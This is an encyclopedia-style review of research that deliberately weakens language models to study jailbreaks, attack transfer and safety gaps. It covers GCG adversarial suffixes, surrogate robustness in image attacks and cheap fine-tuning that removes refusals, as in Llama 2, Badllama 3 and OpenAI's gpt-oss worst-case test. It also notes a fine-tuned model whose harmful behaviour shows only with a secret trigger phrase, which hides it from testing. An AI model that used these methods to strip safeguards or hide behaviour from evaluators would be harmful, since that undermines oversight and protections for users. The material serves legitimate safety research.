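# Deliberately weakened language models in research on jailbreak transfer and vulnerability

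## Safety training, jailbreaks and the reasons for weakening a model

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Developers turn them into chat assistants through further training, part of which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. Users have found many prompts that get round this safety training, and automated programs find more. Some researchers study the problem using models they have made less safe themselves. A weakened model is a copy of a model in which someone has deliberately undone some or all of the safety training or the training against attacks. Comparing it with the original can help explain why attacks work, when an attack on one model also works on another, and whether a defence is as strong as it looks.

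### How developers make a chat model

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and acquires most of its knowledge and skill. The resulting base model continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses, so that users can call on its skills by asking. Neither stage restricts what users may ask for. Safety training adds that restriction by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering the rest.

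In the simplest method of safety training, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it is likely to refuse. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. Some developers also use unlearning. The version that Jain and colleagues analysed rewards the preferred response and directly penalises the other.

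In current practice, the stages are less distinct. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) covers safety measures that begin in pretraining, such as filtering and rephrasing the training text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models complied with more harmless requests when such measures were introduced earlier in pretraining. Safety training also doesn't always aim for refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI moved from training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright to training that focuses on the safety of the answer itself. A model trained this way may answer a biology question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. Removing its refusals would therefore undo only part of its safety training.

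Adversarial training has a different origin and a different object. It trains a model on inputs built to cause errors, so that the model comes to resist them. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers express it as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, δ for a change to the input within a set limit, and L for the loss, which grows with the model's error. The inner step searches for the change that most increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. This adversarial training is separate from training a model to refuse harmful requests. It can be applied to image classifiers, which do not refuse requests, and chat models can learn to refuse without it. Developers of chat models often combine the two. According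 to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), the company applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to both benign and harmful queries, and also used the model itself to apply adversarial attacks.

### Jailbreaks, suffixes and transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, it may wrap the request in a role-play or translate it into a language that few people write. Jain and colleagues work with two explanations from earlier research. The first is a conflict of aims, in which the input ties a harmful task to an innocent instruction and the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. The second is a gap in coverage. Safety training uses much less varied data than pretraining, so a model can sometimes process a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

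Prompt injection shares many techniques with jailbreaking but is a separate problem. An attacker hides an instruction in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the model is meant to read but not obey. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

An adversarial suffix is a string that, when added to a prompt, makes a model more likely to comply with the request. An optimisation program searches for the string, so a person doesn't have to devise it. The usual baseline for such programs is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

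GCG needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, but most commercial models give outsiders only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs. An attacker can still develop an attack on one model, the surrogate, and try it on another, the target. If the attack succeeds on the target, it has transferred.

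Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on small open-weight models, chiefly two versions of Vicuna, and tried them on commercial models. The suffixes succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suggested that the rates on the GPT models may have been high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled them. All these models are long out of date, so the percentages are no guide to current ones. The variation between targets is more informative, because the same suffixes could be a serious attack on one company's model and nearly useless against another's.

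### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that a judge, which can be a rule or a model, counts as successful. A crude judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases, while a more careful one is a second language model with a written rubric, but both kinds make errors.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that this rate is only an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from all the requests that matter. If a researcher tries a suffix on 100 harmful requests and the judge counts 30 successes, the rate is 30%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%.

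Suppose next that a weakened copy of the model, tried on another 100 requests, gives 40 successes, ten more than the original. If the two models were equally vulnerable, chance alone would still produce a gap of ten points or more in about one such experiment in seven, by the chi-squared test that *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses to compare rates. With 1,000 requests for each model and the same percentages, chance would produce the gap less than once in 100,000 experiments. Very small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when every attempt succeeds. After N successes in N attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.025 to the power 1/N, which is 48% for five attempts and first exceeds 50% at six.

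The number of tries per request matters at least as much as the number of requests. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure 392 from a published comparison in which a rival method scored 89% against 31% for GCG. The rival method's score counted the best of 392 sampled responses per request, while GCG's counted a single response, so the two percentages measure different things.

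To show how far repetition alone can go, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. This figure overstates the danger because, as they point out, many of the requests were not really harmful. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, avoid the confusion by using two separate measures. They sample ten responses to each prompt and define the jailbreak's strength as the mean of the judge's scores and its success as the highest score.

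### What researchers use weakened models for

Researchers weaken a model either by training it further on examples that counteract its safety training or by editing its internals. One target for editing is the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that separates refusing from complying. Weakening can also be partial. A series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, provides intermediate models between the fully safety-trained model and a weakened or untrained one.

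Researchers can use weakened models as easier versions of a hard problem. Suffix search is difficult partly because text is made of separate tokens, so a program cannot adjust it in arbitrarily small steps, as it could the brightness of a pixel. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof covers arbitrary networks, and the search may well be easier on a particular trained model. Mathematicians often approach a hard optimisation problem by solving a simpler version and gradually changing it into the original, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Wang and colleagues applied this approach to a chain of progressively weakened models, since a model's weights, unlike tokens, can change in small steps. The method produces attacks and also records how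 a suffix has to change as the safety training gets stronger.

A weakened model can also serve as a surrogate for a model that outsiders cannot inspect. The case for weakening is less obvious here, because an attack may succeed on the surrogate only because its defences are weak, and then fail on the target. The attack is worth studying only if it exploits something the two models share. Angell and colleagues tried to make surrogates more like the target through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's responses. They trained the surrogates on the target's answers to harmless requests, and attacks developed on them transferred better than attacks developed on the same models before distillation. The training data also included refusals to preserve the surrogates' safety behaviour, so the result supports the idea that resemblance helps attacks transfer but is not evidence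 that weakening does.

The third use of weakened models is to measure what safety training contributes, by comparing two models that differ only in that training. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the "safety gap" as the difference between what an open-weight model will do with its safeguards in place and what it can do once someone has removed them. In tests on Llama 3 models of several sizes, the dangerous capabilities that emerged after removal grew with the size of the model. Developers need the same comparison for their own products. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5's ability to run an influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so Anthropic needed a version without the refusals to establish that the underlying ability was still well below what an autonomous operation would need.

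Comparison is the most straightforward of these uses, but it is hard to obtain two models that differ only in safety training. Jain and colleagues compared Llama base models with the corresponding chat versions and found that the chat versions process safe and unsafe inputs in more clearly separated ways. The chat versions had also gone through instruction tuning, so the comparison mixes its effects with those of safety training. Comparing a chat version with a weakened copy of itself comes closer to isolating the effects of safety training, provided that the weakening has not damaged anything else. Researchers usually check for such damage by measuring the model's competence. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) counts an attempt to strip a model's safety training as successful only if the model remains about as capable as before.

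### Base, helpful-only and unfiltered models

Weakening a model changes its weights, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input. A weakened model will often comply with a plainly worded harmful request. So will several other kinds of model and system, and the differences between them affect what an experiment can establish.

| | History of the weights | Likely response to a plainly harmful request |
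|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining only | Continues the text, with no settled policy |
| Helpful-only model, strictly defined | Pretraining and instruction tuning, never any training to refuse | Complies |
| Weakened model | Full training, some of it later undone | Complies more often than the original |
| Deployed system with its outer filters off | Full training, nothing undone | The model itself still tends to refuse |

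Base models are a less neutral starting point than the table suggests, because they are not always free of safety behaviour. In an experiment from *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a June 2026 study, researchers trained base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests. This may be partly because pretraining text now contains a lot of writing by and about chat assistants.

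Strictly, a "helpful-only" model is one that its developer never trained to refuse, and developers keep such versions to measure dangerous capabilities. In practice, people also use the term for models that learned to refuse and then had the refusals trained out, which are weakened models. The FAR.AI toolkit uses the term in this way, and the main experiments in *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* also started from safety-trained models. Some effects of the earlier training can remain. In that study, the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and when it did comply, it often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. Before a helpful-only model is used as a baseline, it is therefore worth checking whether it ever had safety training, but developers do not always disclose this.

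Outer filters are programs separate from the model, usually classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted customers. Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, because its refusals are trained into the weights. Anthropic had a separate helpful-only version for tests without any such training.

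Filters alone can change a measured result. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but with safeguards it did about as well as its predecessor. Filters also make the results of jailbreak research on commercial systems harder to interpret. When an attack fails against a product like Fable 5.1, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. A weakened open-weight model can help researchers study only the model's refusals, not the filters.

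## The precedent in image recognition: slightly robust surrogates

Some years earlier, researchers working on image classifiers studied a related question, which was how robust a surrogate should be for attacks on it to transfer. Adversarial training makes this easy to study because it has an adjustable limit, ε, on the size of the changes to an image, and a larger ε generally gives a more robust classifier. Researchers can vary ε to produce surrogates ranging from undefended (ε = 0) to highly robust. These surrogates are closer to the intermediate models of language-model research than to weakened models in the strict sense, because nobody undoes any training to make them.

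An attack on a classifier alters an image so slightly that a person would barely notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a wrong label chosen in advance, and it transfers much less often.

### Where transfer peaks

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ten versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network (a standard design for image recognition), with ε from 0 to 5. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, each showing a different class of object, and assigned each a random target class. They then used every surrogate to develop a targeted attack for each photograph, and tested the altered photographs on other classifiers. The attack could change each colour value by at most 16/255 of its full range.

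The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the chosen label, for three of the ten surrogates. ViT and CLIP are transformers, so their design is quite different from the surrogates'. CLIP also learned to match images with captions rather than to classify images.

| Target | Surrogate with ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
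| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

For the convolutional targets, the best surrogate had an ε of about 0.1, a very small amount of robustness. Here ε limits the overall length of the change to an image (the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all the colour values). An attack that changed every colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel image by the maximum allowed would have a length of about 24. For the transformers, the best ε was higher. The best ε also depended on the objective that the attack maximised. With a different and generally weaker objective, the surrogate with ε = 1 beat the one with ε = 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional targets. The exact value of 0.1 therefore matters less than the general pattern that a little robustness helped a great deal, while a lot of it helped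 less or did harm.

That pattern holds only for ordinary targets. When Springer and colleagues tested the attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, those developed on the undefended surrogate did not transfer. Success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

To find out why slight robustness helped, Springer and colleagues studied features, the patterns in an image to which a network's internal units respond. They altered one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated image, then checked whether another network also responded to the two images alike. The average similarity between ViT's responses was 0.07 with the undefended surrogate, 0.21 with slightly robust ones and 0.09 with the most robust, where 1 means identical responses. Springer and colleagues infer that slightly robust networks rely on features that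 many other networks share. They suggest that highly robust networks don't use the fragile features on which ordinary networks partly depend, so an attack developed on them leaves those features unchanged. All the surrogates in the main experiments were versions of ResNet50, so those experiments don't show whether other designs would behave the same way.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute the peak to two properties of the surrogate that adversarial training pushes in opposite directions. Both concern the surrogate's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the model's loss fastest. An attack program follows this gradient.

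Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The higher it is, the more likely a change that raises the surrogate's loss will also raise the target's. Smoothness describes how steady the surrogate's gradient stays as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the greatest curvature of the loss around an image, σ (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives), and a smaller σ means a smoother model. On a smooth model, a direction that works at the original image keeps working farther from it, while on a less smooth model the search for a change is more likely to get stuck on a local quirk of the surrogate.

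Adversarial training improves smoothness because of what it penalises. Its loss equals the ordinary loss plus the extra loss that the worst permitted change causes. If the model already fits the image well, the loss is near a minimum there, its slope is close to zero, and the extra loss is approximately

max over δ of [ L(x + δ) − L(x) ] ≈ ½ σ ε²

Training that keeps this quantity low has to keep the curvature low, and the pressure to do so grows with the square of ε. It also trains the model on altered images that differ from natural photographs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of a target trained on ordinary photographs. They tested this by altering the training data in other ways, such as blending pairs of photographs, and most of these alterations also reduced gradient similarity.

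In their measurements on two sets of images, curvature fell steeply at small values of ε and then levelled off, while gradient similarity went on declining. An example with invented numbers shows how a moderate amount of adversarial training can therefore produce the best surrogate. Suppose attacks on an undefended surrogate transfer 40% of the time. The first step of adversarial training adds 20 percentage points through greater smoothness, the next adds 10, and the gain keeps halving. Each step also lowers the rate by 4 points because gradient similarity falls. The transfer rate then goes from 40% to 56%, 62%, 63%, 61.5% and 58.75%. It peaks at the third step, the last one at which the gain exceeds the loss, and after ten steps the surrogate is no better than at the start.

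Across all the kinds of surrogate that Zhang and colleagues trained, smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in attack success, depending on the target and on how much the attack could change the image. These correlations do not establish a cause, but if smoothness is what helps, a method that makes a surrogate smoother without making its gradients less similar to the target's should do better than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues combined a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input with a training method that tended to improve gradient similarity. In one typical comparison, targeted attacks on VGG16 succeeded 33% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 52% with an adversarially trained one and 78% with the combined method. Slight robustness therefore seems to be one way to get a good surrogate, but probably not the best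 way.

The peak also appeared in attacks on commercial services. When Zhang and colleagues sent altered images to Alibaba's recognition service, untargeted attacks succeeded 52% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 83% with a mildly robust one and 60% with a highly robust one. The mildly robust surrogate also did best on Amazon's and Baidu's services, by smaller margins.

### Two newer studies with different answers

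Two later studies seem to disagree with this, and with each other. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that robust models are stronger surrogates than ordinary ones. They trained 36 network designs adversarially. For the transfer tests, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attacks were untargeted, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Attacks from ordinary surrogates reduced accuracy to 33% on ordinary targets and 48% on robust targets. Attacks from robust surrogates reduced it to 27% on ordinary targets and 13% on robust targets.

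The 13% partly reflects the lower starting accuracy of robust targets, which averaged 64% on unaltered photographs, compared with 78% for ordinary targets. Robust surrogates reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 51 or 52 points. Their advantage over ordinary surrogates was about 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 against robust ones. Even the smaller advantage disappeared in some closely related pairs. For example, attacks from the ordinary version of DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary version of DenseNet201, a larger relative, to 8%, while attacks from the robust version reduced it to 12%. This makes sense if resemblance matters, since two related models with the same training already have similar gradients.

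Awad and colleagues used only one strength of adversarial training, with a limit of 2/255 on the change to each colour value. This gives two points to compare, one ordinary and one robust, which are too few to show a peak between or beyond them. Their result is compatible with the curve of Springer and colleagues but does not test it.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine untargeted attacks across 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which mainly examines whether disclosing a defence helps attackers. They found that attacks work best when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, undefended targets mislabelled 6% of unaltered images. Attacks from undefended surrogates raised their average error to 77%, while attacks from defended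 surrogates raised it only to between 21% and 28%. Defended targets mislabelled 12% of unaltered images, and their average error rose to 15% with undefended surrogates and to between 19% and 21% with defended ones. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the differences were smaller.

One of the nine attacks, LGV, comes close to using a weakened model. It trains the surrogate further before attacking it, without adversarial training, and Fenaux and colleagues believe that this may reduce a defended surrogate's robustness. On CIFAR-10, with the defended surrogate of median robustness, LGV raised the error of undefended targets to 92%, while no other attack raised it above 30%. Against defended targets, LGV ranked sixth of the nine. If the conjecture is right, reducing the surrogate's robustness made it much more effective against undefended targets but gave no such benefit against defended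 ones.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better among defended models, and found no reliable correlation. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and randomly chose one from each tenth of the ranking, which gave them only ten surrogates. The correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9, which is consistent with both a strong relationship and none. A correlation coefficient also measures how well a straight line fits, so it could be close to zero even if robustness mattered a lot, provided transfer rose and then fell as robustness increased. The ten models also came from different research groups and differed in design and training method, whereas Springer and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only ε.

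The studies agree that robust surrogates do better against robust targets. Zhang and colleagues provide a reason, having found that adversarial training barely changed a surrogate's gradient similarity to an ordinary target (0.141 before, 0.139 after) but raised its similarity to an adversarially trained target from 0.131 to 0.178. On the invented curve above, the loss at each step would become a gain, and the peak would move towards greater robustness or vanish.

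The two newer studies conflict on ordinary targets, with robust surrogates doing better in one and far worse in the other. The size of the permitted change may explain part of the difference. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues allowed 16/255 and Fenaux and colleagues allowed 4/255. Smoothness should matter more when an attack moves further from the original image, and in one set of untargeted results from Zhang and colleagues, the benefit of mild adversarial training grew from about 4 points at 4/255 to 35 points at 16/255. The defended surrogates may also have been too robust. Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from a public benchmark that ranks ImageNet models by their resistance to changes of 4/255, twice the limit that Awad and colleagues used in training. Many of these models could be well past the level of robustness at which attacks transfer best. None of these four papers tests either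 explanation by repeating one study with the other's settings.

Transfer rates also depend on the images used, because some images yield more transferable attacks than others. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained a surrogate and 100 targets to read handwritten digits, using the same data and design and varying only the random starting weights. They then made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images and recorded what share of the targets each version fooled. For untargeted attacks, this share had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among versions of the same image, but 0.18 across the whole collection.

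### What does not carry over to language models

A jailbreak resembles a targeted attack more than an untargeted one, because a garbled answer is useless to the attacker. The 2021 results are therefore a closer precedent than the two newer studies, which used only untargeted attacks. But the classifiers in these experiments mostly learned the same labels from the same photographs, whereas developers of chat models use different data and teach different rules about what to refuse. This gives less reason to expect two chat models to share the features that an attack exploits.

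The larger difference is that text is discrete, so an attack program has to replace whole tokens and cannot follow the gradient in small steps. Gradients still exist, since the model converts each token into a list of numbers, and GCG uses them to find promising replacements. But each replacement is a large change, so the gradient before it may be a poor guide to the loss after it. Zhang and colleagues define smoothness as the curvature immediately around an input, which may have little to do with how easily a search moves from one token to another.

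Jailbreaks also need not make small changes. Image attacks are limited so that a picture of a dog still shows a dog and the correct label stays the same. An adversarial suffix can be a long run of obvious gibberish, and a role-play prompt may share almost no words with the plain request. The attacker usually writes the whole prompt and does not need to hide it from anyone. Without a natural limit on the change, researchers have no equivalent of ε for making a language model slightly robust. They can stop safety training early or undo part of it, but this changes how readily the model refuses, and the image experiments are no evidence that it also makes the model smoother.

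## Fine-tuning that removes refusals, from early demonstrations to release tests

The usual way to weaken a language model is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Companies routinely fine-tune models for particular jobs, such as answering customers' questions. In 2023, researchers showed that fine-tuning could also remove most of a model's refusals, quickly and for very little money. Some developers and evaluators have since used it to test what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it.

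### The early demonstrations

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat directly and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI does not release, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5. A response had to carry out the request to score 5, so a garbled answer did not count merely because it wasn't a refusal.

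Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ten examples raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50%, and 100 raised it to 80%. They also tried ten examples with no harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, yet the rate reached 87% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% on Llama.

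The fine-tuned models kept much of their general ability. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 originally and 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. The version trained for obedience scored 6.62. On seven legal tasks, the 100-example version was better than the original at writing free answers and worse at choosing between fixed answers.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training changes a model only superficially, and that a business that fine-tunes a model cannot assume it will remain as safe as the original. They recommended testing models again after fine-tuning, but also showed that such a test could miss harmful behavior. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 4% on the ordinary requests and 63% when a secret phrase was added to them.

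The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many weights as the one in that experiment, but it was no harder to change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the larger model for less than $200. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The original model refused 95% of the 783 harmful requests in their own test set, and the fine-tuned version refused 0.6%. Its scores on two general benchmarks each rose by one percentage point, so there was no sign of damage. The refusal rates were measured mostly by searching for stock phrases, and are little evidence of how useful the answers were.

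Lermen and colleagues concluded that safety training does not effectively prevent misuse once a developer has published a model's weights, and that the developer cannot take the weights back. They therefore urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model's weights. They kept their own model, data and exact method private.

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reduced the time needed to remove refusals to minutes. Standard methods took five minutes and under $0.50 for Llama 3 8B, and 45 minutes and under $2.50 for the 70B version. Newer methods took one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. On HarmBench, a public collection of 510 harmful requests, the resulting models had attack success rates comparable to those of the best jailbreaks. They also did almost as well as the originals on multiple-choice tests of general ability. Volkov noted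 that the attack success rate does not measure the quality of an answer, and left measuring quality to later work. The paper concluded that costs could fall another two to ten times in 2025.

The fall from $200 to $2.50 for a model of the same size exaggerates the progress, because Lermen and colleagues' budget included the cost of producing training data, whereas Volkov reused data from earlier projects and counted only computing time. Even so, cost was no longer much of an obstacle by 2024.

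### Why harmless data also erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could remove some of a model's refusals even when nobody intended it. They fine-tuned the same two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, which developers use to make models more helpful. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after, in per cent. The starting values differ because each collection comes with its own standing instructions, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning.

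| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| Ordinary instructions, collection A | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Ordinary instructions, collection B | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| Instructions about images | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

The objective of fine-tuning makes this less surprising. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change to them, training looks for

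min over Δθ of the sum over examples of [ −log p(response | prompt; θ + Δθ) ]

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the responses in the new data as probable as possible. The training objective doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so changes that improve the fit to the new data can also weaken refusals.

That explains why refusals can erode, but not why they often do. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes, without testing either. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something new. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and refusal. Almost every example in a collection of ordinary instructions shows the assistant doing what the user asks, so a model trained on them could learn to comply more generally.

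They also mixed 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into collection A, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 32% to 22%, still four times its starting rate. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 92% to 23%, probably because the safe examples made up half of the data instead of a small fraction. The forgetting explanation predicts that safe examples would help, because they remind the model of its earlier training. But they are also examples of refusal, which would counteract a general lesson to comply, so these results don't distinguish between the two causes.

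After longer training on collection A, the rate fell from 32% to 23%. Qi and colleagues suspect that overtraining had reduced the quality of the model's answers to harmful requests. This can explain only part of the drop, because the rate also fell from 45% to 37% on the cruder test, which looks for stock refusal phrases. The model therefore seems to have refused somewhat more often too. These differences are small, and safety scores can vary between fine-tuning runs.

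The argument that safety training is shallow rests on how little data it takes to reverse it. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to refuse. The ten examples that reversed this training cannot contain the knowledge needed to answer 330 different requests in 11 categories, so the model must already have had that knowledge, and safety training must mainly have controlled when it was used. Lermen and colleagues saw similar generalisation. Their training data had nothing on copyright infringement, but the fine-tuned model stopped refusing most requests of that kind too.

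Training meant to delete knowledge is also easy to undo. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test, and the unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32%, close to chance. After the most effective tampering (any change to a model's weights or internal activations), seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 weight updates, and for six methods a single update restored more than 25 percentage points. That is too little training to teach much biology from scratch, so the unlearned models probably still held most of the knowledge.

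Brief fine-tuning disturbs other learned behaviour as well as refusals, so the ease of removing refusals does not prove that they occupy only a small or simple part of the network. GPT-3.5 Turbo's MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after training on collection A, a larger drop than after training on 100 harmful examples. "Shallow" fairly describes how easily fine-tuning overrides safety training, but finding where the network produces refusals requires experiments on its internal parts.

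### The gpt-oss release test

Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's published account of safety testing for Llama 2 did not address the possibility that someone might fine-tune the model to misuse it. By contrast, before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test, in which they assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

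The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, while scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained the model to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser. This second stage goes beyond weakening the model because it tries to add abilities as well as expose existing ones.

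The biology results show why refusal rates are a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to removing refusals and to browsing.

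The main comparison for the release decision was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the worst-case version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High as well. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, with browsing.

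Fine-tuning achieved very little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on security exercises did not fix them. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

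According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models. The evidence for this second conclusion is stronger than it may look, because they did not fine-tune the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Even so, on most of the biology tests at least one rival matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

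The first conclusion is less certain. A search for the worst case can always miss something, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI designed the study, ran most of it and had an interest in the outcome, although the outside tests supported the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging a release by how much it adds. A series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to matter.

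### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Releasing model weights would be less risky if refusals could survive fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. Some work during or after fine-tuning, which is feasible for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and controls the process. Open-weight developers lose that control at release, so they have to build in the protection beforehand. One way is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights to make the attack fail.

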